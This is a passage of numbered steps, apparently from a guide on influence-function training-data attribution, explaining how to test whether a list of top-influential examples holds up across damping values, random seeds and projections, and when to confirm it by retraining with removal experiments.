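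5. **Measure the other sources of change.** At the original λ, repeat the calculation with a different sample of curvature data, a different random projection and, if possible, a model trained from another seed. If a new seed replaces eight of the top ten and a tenfold change in λ replaces two, damping is not the main reason to distrust the list.

6. **Separate the stable examples from the rest.** Examples that stay near the top at all three values of λ do not owe their place to the exact choice of λ within that range. Report the others together with the λ at which they appear.

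7. **If the lists still differ and the decision is important, retrain.** Remove the top group from each list in turn, along with a random group of the same size for comparison, and use several seeds for each.
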